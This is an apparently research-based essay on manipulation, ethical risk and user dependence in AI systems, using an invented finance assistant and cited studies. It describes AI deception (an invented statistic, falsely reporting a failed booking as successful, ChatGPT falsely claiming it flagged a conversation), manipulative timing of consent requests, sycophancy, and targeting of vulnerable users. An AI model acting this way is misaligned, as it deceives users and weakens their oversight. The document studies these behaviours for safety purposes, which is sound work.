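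An argument about justice then covers how benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are distributed among groups. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for minimal benefit must receive compensation. Suppose the finance assistant pays small traders on the last permitted day so that its users earn more interest. The traders gain nothing and risk running short of cash, and the users' total gain, however large, wouldn't justify that. The company would have to change the arrangement or not deploy the assistant.

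Once the team has removed such arrangements, it works with the affected groups or their representatives to agree on the remaining trade-offs. Porter and colleagues recommend including an independent person, such as an ethicist, so that the most powerful participants don't dominate.

The PRAISE paper uses an imaginary robotaxi service as its example. It leaves open how to measure psychological harm, lost privacy or limits on autonomy, and when a limit on autonomy becomes "undue". It also places discrimination under harm, partly for practical reasons, though it acknowledges that discrimination doesn't always cause harm. Its reasoning is that discrimination is plausibly always a *possible source* of harm, so a team can treat it as a hazard without waiting for an injury.

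### Ethical risk as a failure of responsibility

PRAISE assesses a whole deployment, while *Ethical Risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) looks at the relationships within it. The paper defines ethical risk as the possibility that someone connected to an AI system will fail to meet an ethical responsibility to someone else connected to it. It criticises a British robotics standard for concentrating on damage to psychological, social and environmental wellbeing. Reckless driving that hits nobody can still be a wrong, even though it may cause no such damage.

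They assume that AI systems are not moral agents. If the assistant invents a deadline, it may have caused the deception, but the ethical failure belongs to people, such as those who designed or supervised it.

One way to work out who owes what to whom is to ask who makes decisions about a risk, who benefits, and who is exposed to it. A person exposed to a risk that someone else controls depends on the decision-maker. This dependence becomes *domination* if no effective rules or procedures constrain the decision-maker's power. A robotaxi passenger depends on the developer but has chosen the ride and can hold the developer to account. Other road users made no such choice and can't keep the cars off their streets, short of campaigning for a ban, so a pedestrian could have a different complaint from a passenger even if both face the same chance of injury.

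Applying the definition requires knowing what people's responsibilities are. A company that recognises few duties will find few ethical risks, just as a company that lists few losses will find few hazards through STPA.

### Four cases in a hazard log

Safety teams keep a hazard log, a working record of each hazard and its causes, likelihood, severity and controls. Four more episodes involving the finance assistant show what this log can capture.

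In one example, an AI assistant tries to persuade a user to move £8,000 from an account paying 1% interest to an equally safe one paying 4%. It falsely tells her that most people her age have already switched, using a statistic it made up. She moves the money and earns an extra £240 a year. A good log would record the invented statistic as a hazard, since the same trick could push someone else into a bad investment. But it would record no harm to this user, and nothing in it would show that the company had wronged her or that it might owe her an explanation despite her gain.

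Another user hands all his bills to the assistant because he hates doing them. He knows that he will get out of practice and that the company may raise its price, and he can cancel whenever he likes. The log would record the risk to him if there were an outage or the company closed, but it would contain the same entry for a user who had become just as dependent without any warning. Healey argues that a surgeon doesn't wrong a patient merely by performing an operation with the patient's free and informed consent, and the same reasoning applies to this choice. If the company made him pay some bills by hand to keep in practice, it would reduce the hazard but override his decision. His consent doesn't cover a flatmate whose heating depends on those payments and who may never have agreed to the arrangement.

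In the next episode, the company has promised that a person will check every payment above £1,000. A software update sends the requests to a mailbox that nobody reads, and the assistant releases 4,000 payments in a month without a check, all of them correct. Hansson describes a heavy load crossing an unreinforced bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. If the bridge holds, judging by the outcome alone would mean that it was right to skip the reinforcement, which few people would accept.

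The log suits this case because an event can count as a hazard without causing an accident. It would record the failed control, how long the failure lasted and how many payments went through. If reviewers normally catch one serious error in 2,000 payments, the company should have expected two that month, with about a 14% chance of none if errors are independent. The clean month is weak evidence that the checks are unnecessary. But the log wouldn't settle whether the company had wronged its customers by breaking its promise and exposing them to a risk they hadn't accepted, or whether it should tell them.

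In a final example, a user asks for a loud alarm whenever the assistant detects fraud. The alarm goes off for a real case while she is cooking, and she is startled and burns her hand. The developer had tested the alarm, and nobody had reason to expect an injury. The log would record the burn, its severity and a possible control, such as a sound that starts quietly. Hanna, following Bradley, notes that a falling boulder harms its victim just as much as one that somebody pushed. Similarly, a log that records only causes and injuries doesn't show whether anyone was wronged, because the entry could be identical if the company had ignored a hundred complaints about the alarm. Once the company has logged this burn, it can foresee the next one, and doing nothing could then wrong the user who suffers it.

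Porter and colleagues would still count the burn as an ethical concern, because they include avoiding harm in ethics. It would not be one if "ethical" referred only to wrongs. The lie about savings is not a safety concern under a definition of safety that requires a possible injury. The missed payment checks belong to both categories. A company would have to track both harms and wrongs to have reason to apologise for the lie and to change the alarm after the first burn.

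## When manipulation is a safety failure

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. It can wrong someone even if they lose nothing, and it can also disable the judgement that a company relies on as a safety check. Researchers disagree about where manipulation begins, and many of the experiments cited as evidence of it measured persuasion in general.

In another episode, the household-finance assistant pays any bill under £200 without asking and requests approval for the rest. It asks a user to raise the limit to £1,000. She declines twice, both times in the morning. At 11.20 one night, it sends her eight routine payments to approve, then asks again for the higher limit. It accurately tells her that she will get fewer interruptions and can reverse the change at any time. She approves all nine requests one after another. Two weeks later, the assistant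 renews a £780 dental plan that she had meant to drop.

The developer had trained the assistant on how often users approve its requests. Users approve more requests late at night, at the end of a long batch, so the assistant learned to ask then, without anyone at the company choosing that time.

### Four features of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) describes manipulation using four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Which cases count as manipulation depends on which of these features a definition requires.

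A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. In a causal diagram, the incentive is present if one arrow runs from the system's action to a person's state of mind and another runs from that state of mind to the reward. In the late-night episode, the path runs from the timing of the request, through the user's tiredness, to her approval. Some systems never act on such an incentive, because they lack the data or the ability. A developer who examines only the training objective may also miss manipulation that a language model learned by imitating novels and web pages.

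Carroll and colleagues use *intent* to mean that the system's behaviour makes sense as planning towards an objective, without claiming anything about whether it has a mind. One test is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. For example, testers could simulate users who are more careful at night than in the morning. If the assistant moved its requests to the morning, the timing probably served to win approval. Requiring intent would exclude a manipulative message that a system produced once, by chance, while trying out behaviours in training. However, researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent, so a rule that required it would be hard to enforce.

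*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. For Carroll and colleagues, influence that people recognise and accept is persuasion, and influence that they recognise but don't accept is coercion. These definitions don't specify what has to be hidden. The user knew that the assistant was trying to get a higher limit, but not that it was asking at 11.20 because tired people are more likely to say yes.

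A definition of manipulation that requires *harm* would exclude some well-meant nudges, such as changing the default on an organ-donor form so that more people register, although critics would reply that overriding someone's deliberation harms them anyway. Dropping the requirement might make the definition too broad, because it could then cover software that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises in order to change what the student believes. Judging harm also requires a baseline, since the £780 is a loss only if the user would otherwise have cancelled the plan.

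A safety team can use these features without settling the definition of manipulation. Engineers can use the incentive to decide what to change in training, covertness to explain why the user's check failed, and harm to rate severity. They don't need to establish intent, because moving the request out of the late-night batch works whether or not the assistant planned anything.

### Persuasion, deception and coercion

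The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The definition of manipulation requires a goal and some covertness, but not harm. The late-night request fits this definition, and much ordinary financial advice might too, since few clients fully understand why an adviser prefers one product to another. The report acknowledges that researchers disagree about where to draw the line.

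Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, in which the deceiver intends someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Manipulation can also use true statements. For example, someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane can talk about real recent crashes. Coercion instead reduces a person's acceptable options to one. The victim's reasoning is intact, and she gives in because that is the rational choice.

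| Form of influence | How it works | How the assistant could obtain the £1,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers honest reasons that the person can weigh | Lists the payments it would have made last month without asking, including one she refused |
| Manipulation without a lie | Exploits tiredness, habit or emotion | Puts the request ninth in a late-night batch |
| Deception | Creates a false belief | Tells her that the bank now requires a £1,000 limit |
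| Coercion | Leaves one acceptable option | Refuses to pay her rent until she agrees |

Some influence fits none of these rows. For example, pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets appeal to emotion and may give smokers no new information, but many people wouldn't call them manipulative.

### Experiments that measured persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the largest experiment on AI persuasion, measured changes of opinion regardless of what caused them. In the experiment, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and gave it one of eight strategies. Telling the model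 to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points compared with a control group, while telling it simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

The models' factual claims were often wrong, so their appeals to facts and evidence may not count as rational persuasion. When the researchers told a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may have been a by-product, though, because another model told to invent evidence made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. The experiment shows that a short conversation can shift political opinions, but it can't show how much of the shift was manipulation.

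*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. A model limited to human typing speed and message length only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The study also measured behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p.

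This experiment measured persuasion too, but it bears on whether users can protect themselves. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of its claims were false. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who rated their views again five to ten months later.

### Experiments that measured manipulation

Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *process harm*, which occurs whenever a system tries to subvert someone's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, which depends on what the person then believes or does. Process harm is close to what philosophers call a wrong, while EU law concentrates on outcomes.

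The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary £1,000, or a similar local sum, between a stable fund and a risky one. The model then argued for one of the funds. Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to a version that had the same hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. A control group instead read cards that favoured one fund.

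Among people who had initially preferred the other fund, 35% of those who read the cards switched most of their money to the promoted one. With the model that had only the hidden goal, 62% switched, and with the model instructed to manipulate, 65% did, a difference between the two versions that was not statistically significant. Participants could also stake a small real bonus on their chosen strategy, and 52% of the card group, 60% of the hidden-goal group and 62% of the manipulation group did so.

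To measure process harm, the team had another AI model search the public-policy conversations for eight cues, including false urgency, appeals to fear and appeals to guilt. The cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. More cues didn't reliably mean more influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on outsiders were associated with more.

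A company that limited only the number of manipulative cues might therefore leave most of the influence in place. The count is also unreliable in difficult cases, because the AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled but 57% of the time on a set of borderline replies. The switching figures measure persuasion of any kind, since some participants may have changed funds because a conversation explained the investments better than cards could. In the health task, the model with only the hidden goal strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did.

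De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Together, five of the apps answered 37.4% of the goodbyes with emotional pressure, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

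The team then asked 1,161 American adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a neutral reply and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity, but not enjoyment, helped explain the longer stays after that message. Anger at the companion's pressure led people to write more but didn't account for the extra time. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants said again that they wanted to leave.

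These messages don't fit easily under a definition of manipulation that requires covertness. A companion that begs a user to stay, saying that it exists only for her, is pleading openly, and it isn't coercing her, because she can still close the app. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines manipulation as taking advantage of people's cognitive biases, which covers both open and hidden pressure. But the most common tactic in the app audit was making the user feel that she was leaving too soon, and a friend might do the same by saying "You're leaving already?" A stricter definition would produce a figure below 37%. Users in the experiment also lost only about a minute and a half, and emotional reliance on such apps is a separate problem.

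There is less evidence of manipulation by AI outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found documented cases of AI-driven influence, but little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI was widespread or more effective than manipulation by people.

### How training can produce manipulation nobody intended

Developers often improve a language model by collecting users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of its replies, training it to give more replies like the popular ones, and repeating the cycle. Ratings record what users thought of a reply at the time, so a reply can earn a high rating either by being good or by making a bad result look good, and training reinforces both.

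*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that training on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate users. The experiments used a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when they heard about the error. After a few rounds of training, the model had learned, without being told to, to report that the booking had succeeded and to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

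In one therapy experiment, only 2% of users were vulnerable, meaning that they would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. Using a second model to remove problematic conversations from the training data sometimes made the manipulation subtler. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not worsen.

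The users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their settings were unrealistic. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they provide little evidence of how often commercial models manipulate people. The finance assistant has a similar incentive to manipulate whenever a payment fails and the user is about to rate its work.

### Flattery in current models

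A milder product of the same training is *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases across medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7% of cases, the models abandoned a correct answer after the user disagreed. The paper also summarises research finding that people rated flattering models' replies more highly and were more willing to use those models again, which gives developers who train on ratings a reason to keep the flattery. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper reporting that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

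Flattery doesn't necessarily lead people into worse decisions, however. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, including how to divide an investment portfolio. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet among people who started on opposite sides, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected people to move further apart.

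Users probably expected some flattery, discounted it, and learned from the rest. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot made them more accurate. A version instructed to flatter more did less to bring the two sides together, but left them no further apart than people who had decided alone. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the participants' opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment, and newer ones were no worse than older ones.

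This is good evidence against treating every flattering reply as a safety incident. It is less reassuring about particular groups. The advice narrowed the gap less among people who used AI less than once a week, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis of chat logs from psychologically harmed users that found high rates of sycophantic messages. The evidence also has little bearing on the finance assistant's request. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot leaned towards what the user already wanted, and users could allow for that, but the finance assistant was pushing for a limit that its user had already refused twice.

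### When manipulation becomes operational

Manipulation becomes an operational safety problem when the system can act on the consent it obtains, when it influences the person who approves its actions, or when the same effect recurs across many users. A chatbot may wrong a poet by praising a bad poem to please them, but this gives a safety engineer little to control.

A system that can act on consent needs to change someone's mind only briefly. Most of the AI's effect on political opinion had faded within ten months, but the £1,000 limit stays in force until the user remembers to lower it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that agents may pose greater manipulation risks because they can buy things and deal with third parties.

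An AI system that manipulates the person who approves its actions weakens a safety control. Suppose one in 50 of the assistant's proposed payments is a mistake, and the user catches nine in ten of these when she is alert. One mistaken payment then gets through in every 500 proposals. If late-night batches reduce her catch rate to three in ten, seven get through. The household's error rate is then seven times as high, even though the assistant makes no more mistakes than before. Raising the limit weakens the control further, because she no longer checks any payment between £200 and £1,000.

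The same reasoning applies to staff who approve an agent's work. An employee who reads the agent's own summary of a disputed payment depends on the agent for the facts, just as the user does.

Security specialists have begun to take a similar view. Following a three-day workshop with 30 experts, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) argues that the definition of a breach by an AI agent should include manipulation and sycophancy as well as security violations and failed tasks. It adds that an organisation can't measure compliance unless it has stated what the agent may do and when its behaviour becomes harmful.

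### Half a percentage point among ten million users

Suppose a company supplies the assistant's language model to many finance apps, which have ten million users in total. When the apps request a higher payment limit in neutral wording at a random hour, 20% of users agree. When the model chooses the wording and the hour, 20.5% agree. That half a percentage point amounts to 50,000 more people.

A reviewer reading individual conversations would be unlikely to notice the effect. Of the 2,050,000 users who agreed, two million would have done so anyway, and the other 50,000 tapped the same button. Only a comparison between large groups can reveal the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 20.5%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a company would need about 101,000 users in each group. A finance app with 100,000 subscribers couldn't run this test even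 if it enrolled all of them, but the model's supplier could if the apps shared their approval figures.

The average can also hide who is affected. The model may have made every user slightly more likely to agree, or it may have learned to concentrate on a vulnerable 2%, as the model in the therapy experiment did. If it raised agreement among those 200,000 people by 25 percentage points and did not affect anyone else, the result would again be 50,000 extra approvals. The company should therefore compare approval rates both overall and among users who are in debt, recently bereaved or new to AI.

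This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to the persuasion experiments. Hackenburg and co-authors reported average shifts in agreement on a 100-point scale, and a half-point shift might not change anyone's vote or purchase. The arithmetic requires a yes-or-no action, such as approving a limit, signing a contract or making a donation.

The number of people an AI system influences is a poor test of manipulation on its own. An accurate reminder to claim a tax refund could lead 50,000 people to act, and the company running the system would have no reason to stop it. Before treating influence as manipulation, the company needs some evidence that the influence bypassed people's judgement.

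### Controls for the late-night request

The company could get such evidence by telling a random group of users how the assistant times its requests. If they approve as often as everyone else, the timing probably works for an innocent reason, such as people having more time for their finances in the evening. If approvals fall sharply once people know, the request depended on their not knowing. As another check, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people afterwards whether they endorse the change. The assistant's user could get a message the next morning asking whether she still wants the £1,000 limit, and the old limit would stay in force until she answers.

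The most reliable control is to have separate software make the request instead of the model. This software would ask about payment limits on its own screen, in fixed wording and at a time the user has chosen, and the developer would leave the user's answers out of the training data. The assistant then could not influence the decision through timing and would get no reward for trying. For requests that the model still has to write, such as a recommendation to switch insurer, the company could show a random share of users a neutral version and compare approval rates. If the rate in any group of users exceeded the neutral rate by more than a set margin, the assistant could no longer make that kind of request but would still pay bills that users had already approved.

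The margin depends on the smallest difference the company can detect. With 100,000 subscribers in two equal groups, that is about 0.7 percentage points overall, and considerably more for a small group such as the recently bereaved. The people most at risk would have the weakest statistical protection, so for them the company might have to ban a tactic without waiting for proof that it works.

These controls would also restrict some good advice. A clear, honest explanation of why a user should leave an expensive insurer ought to win more approvals than a neutral message, so the comparison would flag it. Someone would have to read the flagged messages and decide whether they had informed users or worn them down.

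## When dependence on an AI system is a safety failure

A person is dependent on an AI system when they cannot easily reduce their reliance on it. Dependence can develop without manipulation, because people stop practising what a good service does for them and arrange their lives around it. It may harm users' finances or their health, as when they become distressed or isolated. Trials have shown that a chatbot's design can make people more attached to it, but they have not shown that ordinary use makes most people ill. The clearest safety problem arises when a service that people depend on fails, changes or closes.

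In this part of the invented case, the company behind the household-finance assistant runs out of money. On a Monday it tells subscribers that the service will end on Friday. One of them has used it for three years. The assistant pays her fourteen regular bills from two accounts, moves money between them the day before each payment, and keeps the timetable in its own database. On Saturday the transfers stop. Her rent payment fails the next Tuesday because the money is in the other account, and she doesn't know which other bills have gone through. Then she gets an electricity bill for £310, when her electricity normally costs about £130 a month. The supplier has misread the meter, but she hasn't looked at a bill since she subscribed, so she pays it.

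Few people rely on AI to run their finances. *From Information to Delegation* (2026), a study of how consumers use AI for financial decisions, found that they mostly wanted information and advice. It found almost no evidence that they let AI make decisions on its own.

### Kinds of dependence

An emotionally dependent person needs the system's company or reassurance and suffers without it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a participant who felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Practical reliance means a person's affairs no longer run without the system, whatever she feels about it. Loss of skill means she can no longer do the task herself. These can occur separately. An accountant who used the finance assistant could still read any bill, but might miss the rent if the timetable disappeared.

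Heavy use of an AI system is not in itself a safety failure. *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic-led study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), gives the example of people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain satellite navigation. The researchers argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Losing the ability to add up the columns of a bill probably wouldn't disempower someone by this standard, but losing the ability to tell that the bill is wrong might.

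The study's scale for reliance depends mainly on how people manage without the AI. The last column below applies it to the finance assistant.

| Level | What the researchers looked for | A household-finance version |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI is one resource among many, and the user functions normally without it | Uses the assistant for every bill, but paid them by hand during an outage |
| Mild | Habitual checking, or discomfort without it | Opens the app ten times a day to look at the balance |
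| Moderate | Difficulty functioning, and distress when it is unavailable | Leaves a letter from the landlord unanswered until the service returns |
| Severe | Cannot function without it | Can't buy groceries without asking whether she can afford them |

### Can the person stop?

Many people stop using AI companions. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of those had quit. People who had used the service intensively were less likely to quit than others, but people who had used it mainly for companionship were no less likely to. The 743 who didn't answer the second survey may have differed from those who did.

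Some products make leaving harder, such as the companion apps that put emotional pressure on users who said goodbye. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes companions that expressed needs of their own, which made users feel responsible for them. One participant's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. A subscriber to the finance assistant is more likely to stay because she has no copy of her payment timetable.

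### Do they still notice errors?

People may do worse without AI after using it only briefly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, about half the participants worked on fractions with an AI helper, which the researchers then removed without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the helper got 71% right, compared with 77% for those who had not. Those who said they had mostly asked for answers got 65%, and those who had asked for hints got 76%. But participants chose how to use the helper, so this last gap may reflect differences between the people.

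The session lasted about 15 minutes, so the result probably reflects missed practice more than the loss of an established skill. The researchers had also given the helper the correct solutions, so the experiment couldn't test whether people stop noticing an AI's mistakes. The finance company could test that by offering subscribers a set of old bills to check, some with errors, when they join and again each year. Loss of skill is even more serious in people whose job is to supervise an AI system, because it weakens human oversight.

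### What happens when the service changes?

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 cases since 2023 in which a company withdrew, restricted or altered an AI companion. For 19 of them, the researchers used software to look for signs of distress in about seven million Reddit posts and comments. After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, although the second estimate was also compatible with no change.

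Do and colleagues distinguish technical continuity (the service still runs) from relational continuity (users can carry on with the companion they know). Suicidal expression and loneliness rose more when a change broke relational continuity, even if the app still worked. Loneliness also rose more when the company provided no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations. The company provided none in 22 of the 30 cases.

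These figures describe what people wrote in public forums, not diagnoses. Except for complete losses of access, the list included only changes that had provoked complaints, so it may exaggerate the effect of a typical update.

People who are able to stop using a chatbot can still suffer this kind of distress. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one chatbot over more than a year. After an update made the chatbot more distant, the user grieved and then stopped using it for good. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), no major platform has deliberately designed how such relationships should end.

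### Trials lasting a month

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent longer with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

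But participants decided for themselves how long to talk, and loneliness may have led some of them to talk more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

Random assignment provides better evidence about the effects of the chatbot's design. For the same amount of time, people who used voice became less dependent than those who typed, but voice users also talked for longer, and a comparison at equal times leaves out any dependence that came from the extra minutes. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their topics freely. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence, so a company can't assume that an assistant is safe just because it only discusses practical matters.

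Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal activity to make a chatbot friendlier or more distant by set amounts. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks of short weekday conversations. At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, and by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, people with friendlier versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended.

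Making the AI friendlier had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. For 23% of participants, ratings of attachment rose over time while ratings of enjoyment fell. The researchers regard this pattern as an early sign of dependency, though it is not a clinical condition. They estimated that one more person would develop it for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a more distant one. The evidence for this estimate is fairly weak, because they tested only for an increase and the result would have been borderline in an ordinary two-sided test.

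*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

### Evidence from everyday use

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion study to Fang's trial. Most users in the study had neutral or practical conversations, while a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Very heavy users showed more signs of dependence and were slightly more likely to say that a change in the chatbot's voice or personality would upset them. The survey respondents were volunteers,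 and neither method can show whether heavy use caused dependence or followed from it.

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, make judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more likely when the user relied heavily on the AI. Some of the most reliant users asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit.

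The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether a person had become more reliant over time or how they managed on days without Claude. The ratings also came from an AI model. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, so good ratings don't rule out this problem, just as they don't rule out manipulation.

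Zhang and colleagues followed the same people for longer. Character.AI users who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. This fits the theory that chatbots displace human company. But the researchers measured all three in the same survey, so people with less company may have turned to the chatbot. The link between chatbot use and wellbeing through time with others was also weak. For each standard deviation increase in how intensively people used the chatbot, wellbeing was only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this link.

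### The Allan Brooks transcripts

A case report can show how harm developed in far more detail than a survey can. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that the chatbot assured him more than fifty times that his discovery was real.

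Steven Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which run to over a million words. For nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Brooks had doubts and repeatedly asked for confirmation, but his dependence was dangerous because he relied on ChatGPT to check its own claims.

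When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It told him it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm. The team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him, and later with general advice about chatbot errors. Adler also reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent to Brooks.

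One case can't establish how common such episodes are, or whether Brooks would have developed a delusion without a chatbot. *Stanford Researchers Analyzed 391,562 AI Chatbot Messages* (Small, 2026) describes a study of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots flattered them in more than 70% of messages, but the study included only people who reported harm, so it is weak evidence about typical users. The Brooks case is stronger evidence about OpenAI's procedures. The company could correct a false statement about what its product can do, and send reports of serious harm to trained staff, without first establishing what caused the delusion.

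### A harm with no moment of failure

Dependence on an AI system is hard to tie to a single moment because it builds up over many exchanges that may each be harmless. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes a test with 810 simulated conversations in which worrying behaviour often emerged over several replies rather than in any single one. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are studying court documents and simulated conversations to learn how unhealthy attachments form. "We're trying to find the right moment to intervene," one of them, Hong Shen, says in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026).

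People also use the app differently, so a single time limit would misjudge some of them. If the finance company treated more than an hour a day in the app as a sign of dependence, it would flag a retired man who enjoys planning his budget but miss a woman who spends four minutes a day asking permission for every purchase.

People may also want to depend on an AI system. A company could respect that by asking users whether they are happy with how much they rely on the product, but using the product may affect their answers. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a friendlier chatbot raised people's interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that such support shifts people's preferences even when they haven't chosen it. Because of this influence, a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a product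 is safe, though the changed preferences can still be genuine, since human friendships also change what people want.

### A comparison with noise at work

Occupational health has long dealt with harms that build up. Factory noise damages hearing over many shifts, so regulators limit workers' exposure. In Britain, employers must take precautions when a worker's average daily exposure reaches 80 decibels, and the legal limit is 87. Each extra 3 decibels doubles the sound energy, so the worker reaches the same exposure in half the time. Hearing tests can reveal early damage before the worker notices it.

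An AI company could borrow parts of this system. It could set a level at which it must investigate, well below the level at which it must stop, and test the same users repeatedly. It could also change the product to encourage less dependence before asking users to limit their use, just as an employer should make a machine quieter before handing out earplugs.

The comparison with noise exposure fails first because dependence has no similar measure of dose. More noise does more damage, but in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment was greatest at a moderate level of friendliness and lower at the highest. Minutes of use are a poor alternative measure, because a person could spend the same hour on a tax return or on asking for reassurance. There is also no equivalent of a hearing test that can detect early dependence in someone who feels fine.

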